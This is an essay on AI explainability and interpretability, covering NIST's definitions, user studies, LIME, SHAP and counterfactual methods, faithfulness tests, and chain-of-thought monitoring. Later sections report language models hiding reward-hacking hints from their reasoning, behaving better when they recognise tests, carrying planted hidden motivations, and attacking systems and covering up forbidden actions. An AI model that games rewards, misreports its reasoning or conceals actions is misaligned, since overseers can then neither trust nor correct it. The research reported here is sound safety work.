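NIST's use of the two terms conflicts with common usage in machine learning. Rudin would call a short decision tree interpretable. In NIST's terms, the tree is explainable if the user can follow it, and interpretable only if the user can also tell what its output means. Broniatowski reproduces a list of rules that predicts which customers will leave a service provider. One rule assigns a probability of 0.20 to customers who have a one-year contract and stream films. The rule is easy to follow, but a manager also has to know whether 0.20 is high and whether it would justify offering a discount. Broniatowski therefore regards simple models as interpretable mainly to data scientists. He is even stricter about LIME and SHAP, a related method that scores how much each input contributed to an output. Both show correlations, and the reader has to work out the mechanism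 as well as the meaning.

The word "why" is confusing here because people use it in two senses. When the applicant asks why the system rejected her, she is asking for a cause, but Broniatowski's sources use "why" to ask about purpose. One source, the engineer Jens Rasmussen, described technical systems as a series of levels. For a loan system, the bottom level is the workstation, and above it come the computation, the neural network, the credit score and finally the loan recommendation. The level below answers "how?" and the level above answers "why?". The system determines the credit score by running a neural network, and it runs the network in order to determine the score, which it uses to recommend loans. On this reading, an answer to "why?" does not explain what caused the decision in a particular case.

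The AI RMF does not keep to this reading. NIST advises organisations to address risks to interpretability by describing why a system "made a particular prediction or recommendation". Most people would call that an explanation, and nobody can be sure it is true without knowing something about the mechanism. Broniatowski's rental example has the same ambiguity. He uses the missing rental history as the interpretation of the rejection, but also as the reason in the "causal explanation" he imagines a human giving the applicant.

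The distinction is difficult partly because it combines two contrasts, detail versus gist and mechanism versus meaning. Detail often goes with mechanism, and gist with meaning, but not always. "The model goes mostly by rental history" gives the gist of a mechanism, while "Of every 100 past applicants with this score, 48 fell behind with the rent" gives exact detail about what an output means. Neither statement fits comfortably under either of NIST's terms. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) had already recognised that implementation details have a gist separate from that of the output.

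NIST has not used the distinction everywhere either. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), which NIST completed five months after Broniatowski's report, uses a single notion of explanation that is broad enough to cover both mechanism and meaning. The AI RMF refers readers to both reports in its advice about interpretability. NIST's *AI Research* (2020), a web page about its explainability work that it no longer updates, mentions both reports and a plan to write a guide that would deal with the "complex entanglement of terminology" in the field.

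NIST's reason for valuing explainability and interpretability is also open to question. It assumes that people perceive negative risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. That is true of some worried users, but an applicant may understand that a biased system has rejected her, and a better interpretation should then leave her just as worried.

### Why keep the two apart?

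The best argument for the distinction comes from engineering. Broniatowski points out that good requirements specify what a system must achieve, such as an accuracy of at least 0.85, and leave the method open. A housing authority that separates the terms can require that an engineer be able to reproduce any rejection from the system's records within an hour. It can also require that nine out of ten rejected applicants can correctly state what the result means and what they could do about it. A printout of the coefficients would meet the first requirement but not the second.

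Separating explainability from interpretability also helps show who can use a given piece of information. Broniatowski gives the example of a system that refuses too many visas because its training data are unbalanced. A developer who learns this can gather better data and retrain the system, but a traveller can't act on the same explanation, except perhaps to conclude that nobody should be using the system. An immigration lawyer would want to know the legal implications. A single requirement for "explainability" would also hide a trade-off. Broniatowski expects that making a system more interpretable may make it less explainable to people without data science training, because a more abstract description leaves out the mechanism.

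The two properties have separate requirements but are not independent, because checking that an interpretation is correct usually takes an explanation. In the rental model, a year as a tenant would raise the applicant's score from 0.1 to 0.7, still short of the 0.85 she needs, but two years would be enough. "Build up a rental history" is therefore good advice only if it says how long. The applicant doesn't have to see the model's weights to learn this, but the person who writes her letter must either see them or test the model with altered inputs.

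### Measuring them separately

Separate requirements also need separate measures, which make sense only if users can understand what an output means without understanding how the system produced it, or the reverse. As preliminary evidence, Broniatowski cites a pilot study by Gleaves and colleagues, who recruited 86 people to try prototype systems that build machine-learning models automatically. The 43 who completed at least one test rated many statements about the system. The researchers then used factor analysis to group statements that people tended to answer alike. They found four groups: discovering new things, making sense of the output (interpretability), explaining how the system generated it (explainability) and using visualisations. The correlation between interpretability and explainability was 0.33, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

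This is only weak evidence that users can have one without the other, because 43 people are very few for an analysis of 39 combined items. The explainability group also accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in the answers, compared with 12 per cent for interpretability. One statement, "I can explain the reasoning behind the predictions the model made", belonged to both groups but was tied more closely to interpretability. NIST would presumably put it under explainability, so the participants' sense of the difference did not quite match NIST's.

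Users who did better on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a tempting wrong answer, found the systems more interpretable. The researchers had expected need for cognition and data science expertise to matter too, but the factors that captured those traits did not predict interpretability. None of the traits significantly predicted explainability.

In a later, larger study, *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) adapted the most reliable items into two six-statement scales, one for interpretability and one for explainability. A typical interpretability statement is "The system's results make sense to me", and a typical explainability statement is "The system allowed me to see how it generated its output". They asked 205 online workers to use Information Tracer, a tool that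 tracks how web links spread across social media, and to judge whether a link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. The participants then rated the tool.

People answered the items within each scale consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for interpretability and 0.89 for explainability. But Gleaves and Broniatowski also found that the two scales correlated at 0.74, more than twice the figure in the pilot. Correcting for measurement error would raise this to about 0.82. They describe the measures as related yet distinct, and their main evidence is that numeracy predicted interpretability ratings but not explainability ratings. The estimated effects were 1.03 points for interpretability and 0.55 for explainability, both with wide margins of error, so the data do not establish that numeracy matters more for one than for the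 other. On these results, most users who felt they understood what the tool's output meant also felt they understood how the tool produced it.

The study's experiment supports the distinction better. Every participant received a tutorial on how the tool calculates its measures, including the rules for the breakout score, which counts the platforms on which a link has spread widely. Half also received a section called "The Bottom Line", which told them that a high score might indicate a campaign, because more platforms mean more people to manipulate, and that most links score 1 or lower. These participants distinguished more clearly between a link with no signs of coordination and the other links. Explaining what the measures mean helped more than explaining only how they are calculated, although the longer tutorial may also have kept participants reading for longer.

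Despite this benefit, the extra section raised interpretability ratings by only 0.37 points on a nine-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and explainability ratings by 0.15. If the interpretability scale measures what NIST means by interpretability, telling people what the output means should have clearly raised their ratings. The study may have been too small to detect the change, or people may be poor judges of how well they understand an output.

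But when the signs of coordination were ambiguous, participants who had read "The Bottom Line" were more inclined to call the link part of a campaign. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) found that exact detail led people to keep exploring while the evidence remained ambiguous. A gist may encourage people to settle a question they should have left open.

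Both properties also depend on whether users understand the system's inputs. An applicant who has never heard of an income-to-rent ratio will struggle with any description that mentions one, whether it covers how the system works or what its output means. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) introduces two scales to measure how well users understand a model's input features, so that designers can base their explanations on features users understand.

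*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, a set of slides posted by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues in June 2025, describes a planned experiment to measure explainability and interpretability separately. Medical students, residents and senior doctors will decide whether to give antibiotics to each of eight hypothetical emergency patients with respiratory infections. A control group will see no model. The others will see predictions from a logistic regression or a decision tree, both developed with data from a hospital in Singapore, and one of three descriptions of the model: a verbatim one, a gist from a computer science perspective or a gist from a clinical perspective. The cases vary in whether the prescribing guideline, a physician's gist and the model favour withholding antibiotics.

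The design separates simplicity from meaning, which NIST's definitions combine, because a computer science gist is simple but still about the model. If this gist helps doctors as much as the clinical gist does, simplicity is what matters, and if only the clinical gist helps, meaning is. The slides report reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.94 for the self-report scales but no results on the doctors' decisions. The next steps listed are finalising the survey and running a pilot.

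Broniatowski and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports cannot show whether someone has misinterpreted an output. They therefore plan to record how strongly participants agree with particular gists and whether their decisions match the model's. The second measure is ambiguous. The researchers expect people to agree more often with a model that is interpretable and explainable, but they also expect people with a poor grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong. A doctor who follows the model may therefore understand it very well or hardly at all, and researchers can tell the difference only when the model gives bad advice.

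## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the system?

People can use an explanation to catch a model's mistakes only if the explanation is faithful to the model. They can check this with a calculator for the rental formula, but a black box requires experiments on the model, and different experiments can favour different explanations.

### How the main methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). When LIME fits its small readable model to the black box's responses, it gives more weight to the altered copies of the input that are closest to the original. The small model is usually a linear one with few inputs. In symbols, LIME looks for the readable model g that minimises

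L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, π sets how much each copy counts, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights of g are the explanation. For the husky, the altered copies had patches blanked out, and the "wolf" score presumably fell most when the snow was missing. The explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because a wide one can include cases where the black box behaves quite differently. LIME also picks the copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same output.

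Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this output and the output for some reference case. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

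The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and n is the total number of inputs. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. This is equivalent to changing the inputs from the reference values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how far the output moves when i changes. The contributions always add up to the difference between the output for the applicant and the output for the reference values. Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the sum.

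A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual input and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is large when x′ misses that output, and d is the distance between x′ and the actual case. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Someone has to decide how to measure distance, since there is no natural answer to whether a year of rental history is a bigger change than one late payment. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies in the data.

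Saliency maps show which pixels an image classifier is most sensitive to. In the basic version, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), software calculates how fast the score for a category would change if each pixel changed slightly, and draws the most influential pixels brightest. The same calculation on the rental score gives 0.6, 0.8 and −0.9 for every applicant. It would put late payments first even for someone who has never paid late, because it measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how far the applicant's values are from other people's.

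### Two true explanations of one rejection

Suppose the average applicant has 4 years of rental history, an income of 3.0 times the rent and 0.5 late payments, for a score of 3.35. The rejected applicant scored 0.1. Because the score is a weighted sum, the order of the changes makes no difference, and each input's Shapley contribution is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that input. The last column of the table shows how much each input alone would have had to change to raise her score to the 0.85 she needed.

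| Input | Her value | Average | Contribution | Change that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental history | 0 years | 4 years | 0.6 × (0 − 4) = −2.4 | About 15 months of history |
| Income-to-rent ratio | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 × (2.5 − 3.0) = −0.4 | A ratio of about 3.44 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.45 | Removal of the one late payment |

The contributions add up to −3.25, the gap between 3.35 and 0.1. Rental history accounts for about three-quarters of that, so a letter based on the attributions would say that the system rejected her for lack of rental history. A letter based on the counterfactuals could just as truthfully say that it rejected her because of one late phone bill, since without it she would have scored 1.0 and passed. The attributions describe what separates her from the average applicant, while the counterfactuals describe what would have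 been enough to change the result. If the phone company recorded the late payment by mistake, she needs the letter that mentions it; otherwise she can't remove the payment, and knowing about the 15 months is more useful.

The choice of reference case matters as much as the choice of method. She could instead be compared with an average first-time renter, who has no rental history but the same 3.0 ratio and 0.5 late payments as before, and who scores 0.95 and gets the flat. Rental history then contributes nothing, and the late payment is the largest factor at −0.45. A landlord who did not want to admit to favouring experienced tenants could use this comparison and still give only correct numbers in the letter.

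The attributions also change if software applies the formula to the probability instead of the score. The average applicant's probability is 0.97 and hers is 0.52. Rental history accounts for 0.32 of this 0.45 difference, and income and the late payment account for about 0.06 each. The order of the changes now matters, so the late payment lowers the probability by only 0.02 if it comes first, when the applicant still looks very safe, but by 0.11 if it comes last.

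### Testing explanations of black boxes

The reason these explanations differ is clear because the formula is visible. When it isn't, people need tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal requirement, that a saliency map should depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. They also trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels, so that there was nothing real to learn. A faithful map should look different after either treatment. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Those maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any classifier.

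In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied what happens when several methods explain the same output. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. They then ran six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, on four datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the output. Data scientists who had to choose between methods mostly used rules of thumb, such as trusting the one they knew best.

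A developer can also make explanations misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided cases by a sensitive attribute such as race, while LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. This was possible because both methods probe a model with artificial inputs, and a model can behave differently on those than on real people's data. An auditor who saw only the explanations would have missed the discrimination, which a comparison of the real decisions across racial groups would have revealed.

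More recent work examines how to score faithfulness, and the scores also conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several tests that are not equivalent. *Comprehensiveness* deletes the inputs an explanation picks out and measures how far the model's score for its original answer falls. *Sufficiency* keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the score remains. Another test checks whether the contributions an explanation assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between two outputs. Shapley values pass this test trivially because their formula guarantees it. The "faithfulness estimate" in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ranges from −1 to 1 and compares the contributions with the changes in the output when software alters the inputs.

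Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three measures (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the rental case, even a single test can rank "no rental history" and "one late payment" differently depending on how it deletes an input. If it sets the input to zero, deleting her rental history changes nothing, because it is already zero, while deleting the late payment moves the score by 0.9, so the late payment ranks higher. If it substitutes the average value, deleting rental history moves the score by 2.4 and deleting the late payment moves it by 0.45, so rental history ranks higher.

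Azzolin and colleagues, whom Shanklin and colleagues cite, concluded from conflicts of this kind that faithfulness may not be a sensible design goal for some networks. Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think everyone means roughly the same thing by faithfulness, but that the idea leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the real one, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the evaluator has to justify each choice by the purpose of the explanation. They applied this to credit refusals in the United States, where lenders must state their principal reasons. They reconstructed a bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons with Shapley values, and found that the setting supported some of the procedure's choices and left others unresolved. Judging the choices by the explanation's purpose seems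 right, but it gives a company room to choose a test that its explanations pass. A faithfulness score is therefore better evidence if someone outside the company fixed the test in advance.

Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with no income figure or an image with a grey hole in it. The model's output for such an input is then little guide to its behaviour in ordinary cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful explanation to predict what happens when someone alters the inputs, and requires the alterations to be of a kind included in the model's training. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) avoids the problem by using artificial data, from which researchers can remove an input cleanly and so know what influenced the model. It also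 warns against confusing the truth about the model with the truth about the world. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would report that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even though that is bad medical guidance.

On large networks, popular methods only partly pass such tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by turning each feature up or down and comparing the effect with what SHAP had attributed to it. SHAP was a weak guide to how much a feature mattered (the correlation was about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect) and no guide to whether it pushed the output up or down (−0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero).

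### Rudin's case for models that need no explainer

Rudin concludes from the weaknesses of post-hoc explanation that nobody should use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations. These explanations rely on a second model that approximates the black box. If the second model matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead, so it must be wrong in some cases. A second model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and a defendant or patient can't tell whether their own case is among those it gets wrong.

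Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and reported that they depended on race. Rudin objects that the journalists had shown only that their own model used race. COMPAS appears to depend on age in a curved way that a linear model can't capture, and age and race are correlated in the data. If COMPAS had been a readable model, anyone could have checked whether it used race. COMPAS also takes in more than a hundred answers, so a typing error in one can change a score without anybody noticing. As an alternative, Rudin offers a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

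This example is relevant to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, which Rudin rejects for data whose inputs already mean something, such as age or income. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be readable. Developers can also spot errors in a readable model and fix the data. She suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. Her milder proposal is to require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

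Much of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models, which replace each weight in a formula like the rental one with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each curve f shows how one input affects the score at each of that input's values. For example, the first year of rental history could count for more than the tenth. The reader can inspect the curves one at a time because, by default, no input changes the effect of another. Rudin and her co-authors write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that these models have worked particularly well on large sets of medical records, where age and disease are related to mortality in complicated ways.

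There has long been evidence that simple models do well. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and colleagues tested 16 classification tasks from drug research and found black boxes more accurate, though the loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model was limited.

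*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. It compared them only with each other, so it doesn't directly show how they compare with black boxes. Explainable Boosting Machines, which are additive models, and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes, which is what a rental or credit model does, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would do best, so a developer who follows Rudin's advice has to try several. Methods that search for the sparsest model also took much longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax".

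Some newer systems come closer to the accuracy of the best black boxes by being readable in a weaker sense. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes a large pre-trained model so that each prediction is a weighted combination of known outcomes from past cases, with weights the user can see. On 55 datasets, its best version averaged 82.87 per cent accuracy, against 83.33 per cent for the strongest version of the original. The difference was not statistically significant, though it would mean 460 more errors in 100,000 decisions. A landlord could see that a prediction rests mostly on five earlier tenants, but a neural network still determines which tenants count as similar, using 512 unnamed numbers. Rudin would probably not call that interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network built from features that people can label, did as well as all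 the black boxes it was compared with on two datasets and slightly worse than XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, on three others. It also beat the ordinary interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so a more complex model could still improve on their accuracy.

Rudin's view has held up well for tabular data. The loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is usually small and often too small to detect, and anyone who claims that a particular decision needs a black box should be able to show how the two compare. There are still good objections to her view. Companies that sell scores make money by keeping their models secret, and a model anyone can read is hard to sell. *Investigating the Duality* also summarises work by Bell and colleagues, who looked at real policy problems and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. Rudin's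 point about faithfulness still holds, because a confusing formula is still the one the model uses, but people may need help understanding it. Her argument is also strongest where the inputs are named variables. A three-rule list cannot draft a letter or summarise a medical file, and people now use language models for both.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text is part of the process that leads to the answer, but it can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the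 hint had almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the cheating.

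Newer studies find higher rates, with large differences between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not explain the differences. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was about 79 per cent for hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 35.5 per cent for those that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given before.

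DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's tests and 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues', so the higher rates should not be read as an improvement since 2025. Young thinks the likely causes of the gap include blunter hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging one, and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning presented the answer as *depending* on the hint. His alternative method, which first searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 per cent, presumably because the reasoning can mention the professor without presenting the answer as depending on his opinion.

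Users, such as an applicant asking a chatbot why it ranked her low, usually read only the final answer, which contains much less than the reasoning. With a rough keyword count, Young found some reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He interprets this as systematic suppression. The gap may instead reflect the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer, because a short reply has little room for reasons.

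Hints in exams are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tests a more ordinary influence, cues about what the user would like to hear. In its 5,100 test cases, the cue appears either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool, and is either stated outright or implied. How often models tailored their answers without saying so depended on where the cue came from and how direct it was. Two changes to the prompt did not reliably close these gaps. More reasoning effort helped the GPT-OSS models in every condition but did not consistently help others. A separate monitoring system that read the transcripts did worse where silent tailoring was more common.

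The same paper points out that tailoring an answer takes little reasoning, so a model may use the chain of thought "as an optional report rather than as a necessary workspace". When a calculation is too long for the model to do without writing it down, more of the reasoning has to happen in the written steps, and it is harder to leave out what matters. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help catch bad behaviour without being a complete record. But models are getting better at reasoning without written steps. Besides the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey mentions OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

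### Looking inside

A model's words may leave things out, but researchers with access to its internal activity can examine that too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, misaligned behaviour reappeared at about 8 per cent. This is better evidence than a plausible story about the model, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it.

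Finding such a pattern usually requires somebody to suspect it first. The natural language autoencoder, the tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that translates activations into text, is meant to turn up things nobody thought to look for. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives an activation h, a long list of numbers, and writes a description z. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training makes the average of

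‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible, where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. A description that leaves out important information leads to a bad reconstruction. After training, the descriptions allowed the second copy to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

One check edited an explanation and tested whether the model's output changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written anything, the description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to alter the model's state. The second line then changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the description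 captured something the model was using, but not that it fully described the plan.

Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation. An automated auditor identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. The tool's descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested in 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Because nobody can check directly what a model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test material more realistic to see whether the signs of suspicion would change. They became rarer, as they should if the measurement is sound.

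The descriptions can themselves be unfaithful. Some contain invented details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such false claims do not become rarer with training. Training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, and a false sentence on the right theme may help as much as a true one. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm what it finds by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation, so running it over a whole transcript takes a lot of computation.

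Other tools make different compromises. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, which lets a researcher ask about something specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this training needs examples whose answers researchers already know, so the oracle must generalise from them to the cases people care about. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. They say it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

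Lindsey explained in December 2026 why Anthropic's team had changed its priorities over the past year. A complete description of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses such tools in monitors of its deployed models, though he says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also has more immediate work, because Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

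Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had found neurons in an image classifier that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in that network's design. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study networks directly instead of training a second model to untangle them, which would remove one source of unfaithful explanations. They would still have to work out how millions of readable neurons combine to produce one answer.

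## Who needs explanations, and for what?

People mostly want explanations because they have something to decide, and an explanation can be true of the system without helping them decide it. With the rental model, the developer decides whether to change it, the letting agent decides whether to act on one applicant's score, and an auditor or regulator decides whether the company may keep selling it. The applicant decides whether to accept the result, correct her file, challenge the decision or improve her chances for next time. A manager at the letting agency decides whether to use the system at all, and cares about how well it would work on the agency's own applicants, whether her staff would accept it and whether it is legal. Members of the public decide, mostly as voters, whether to let landlords score people this way.

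One person can face several of these decisions, and two people with the same job may know very different things. So researchers have proposed more precise ways to describe an audience.

### Roles, wishes and knowledge

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) classifies people by their relation to the system. Creators own or build it. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system. In the paper's loan example, the clerk who deals with customers is an operator, and the executors are the senior staff who decided what the lender does with each score. The distinction matters to applicants because a clerk who only passes on refusals may be unable to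 change one, however good the system's explanation is.

The scheme also includes people who are easy to overlook. A past tenant whose records helped to train the rental model never sees its outputs, so explanations of them are no use to him. He may want to know what the company does with his records and what would happen if it deleted them. Deleting them wouldn't change a neural network until the company retrained it, but it would immediately change a k-nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new case with stored ones. Examiners look at past decisions, so they need the explanations people received at the time, or a way to regenerate identical ones. LIME can fail to regenerate them because two runs may explain the same output differently.

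In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) collected 29 wishes about AI systems from more than 100 publications and assigned them to five classes of people. Developers, for example, want to verify that a system works as intended, and users want it to be usable and want to trust it no more than it deserves. Affected parties want fairness. Deployers, who decide where to use a system, want people to accept it and want it to comply with the law, and regulators want to know who is accountable for mistakes. Most of the publications claimed that explanations would satisfy these wishes but did not test this. Where a publication did not say who held a wish, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers think people want than of what people want. Other papers have adopted the five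 classes anyway, including *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which applies them to the European Union's AI Act.

Langer and colleagues also make a distinction that I would expect to outlast the list.

A person may want a system to be fair and also want to be able to tell whether it is. Explanations can directly help people tell whether a system is fair, but they make it fair only if someone acts on what they reveal. If a rental applicant learns that a biased model rejected her, she still won't get the flat unless someone reverses the decision.

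Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that grouping people by role mixes up what they know with what they need. They classify knowledge by type and by subject. It can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (knowing how to use the tools) or personal (drawn from experience), and it can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. They describe needs separately, as two long-term goals (understanding and trust) with seven objectives and five tasks below them. The objectives include debugging a model, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting one. A single task can serve several objectives. For example, a letting agent might check whether an applicant's score is reliable before following it, and the applicant's lawyer might make the same check to contest it.

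A medical example shows how a role label can mislead. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide people into model builders, breakers and consumers. Suresh and colleagues point out that "consumer" could describe both a doctor who uses a diagnostic model and her patient, who knows far less medicine. Tomsett and colleagues' label "executor" doesn't separate them either, since the doctor decides which treatment to offer and the patient decides whether to have it. Tomsett and colleagues themselves debated which of the two was the executor. If the doctor is also a data scientist, designers who label her a "user" and assume that users lack technical knowledge would give her a short summary, when she could learn more from the model's coefficients.

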